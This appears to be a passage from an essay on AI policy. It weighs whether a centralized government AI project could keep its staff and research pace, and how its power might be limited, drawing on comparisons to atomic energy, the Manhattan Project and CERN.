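Some designs are meant to keep the benefits of a single project while giving it less power. The project could train one model and let many companies adapt it and compete to sell it, as Belfield's licensing plan would allow. Congress could also bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because a project that became very powerful could ignore them, while a company facing competitors has to keep selling to survive.

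Atomic energy gives some reason for hope. In 1954, eight years after creating the government monopoly, Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors under license. But Congress could do this and keep control of bombs because reactors and bombs are different machines. With AI, the system that a company sells to the public may be the same one that a government could misuse.

*AI centralization and the One Ring* is a deliberately one-sided warning about centralized power, but even it accepts that a single project may be the best available option, because separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. If a single project is best, the partnership with allies has an advantage over a purely national project, since a president would find it harder to misuse a shared project in secret. That advantage would be small if the cluster were on American soil and only American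 officials could control it.

### Could a public lab keep its staff and its pace?

Researchers who opposed a takeover could resign, and security rules meant to keep out foreign spies might drive away some who supported it. According to Belfield, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Many government sites admit only citizens. Belfield expects these rules to slow research and make it harder to hire and keep people. Private labs would need similar security to keep a determined state out, so some of these problems come from secrecy, whoever owns the lab.

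Pay is an easier problem to avoid. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let unhappy researchers leave. But civil service pay scales don't apply at 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, because outside contractors employ the staff. The Manhattan Project also used contractors. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. The project's scientists accepted hard conditions because of the war, and many of the best known returned to universities when the war ended. An AI project might have to keep its researchers for years in peacetime, while private companies offered them fortunes.

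Government-funded projects have a mixed record on speed. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of government money, and that an American committee ignored a British report that an atomic bomb was possible. The first test came about three and a half years after the full effort began in December 1941. CERN's council approved its largest particle collider in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008. That pace is reasonable for a machine physicists will use for decades, but a frontier model built that slowly would be obsolete before it was finished.

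A merged AI project would have more chips than any single lab, but Forethought notes that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel the benefit. Aschenbrenner thinks a project without that advantage would risk losing to China. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal and would limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public, so they see less reason to hurry. A slow public lab would make the world safer only if its rivals slowed down too. Otherwise the most advanced models would come from elsewhere, and the government would still have to find a way to control them.
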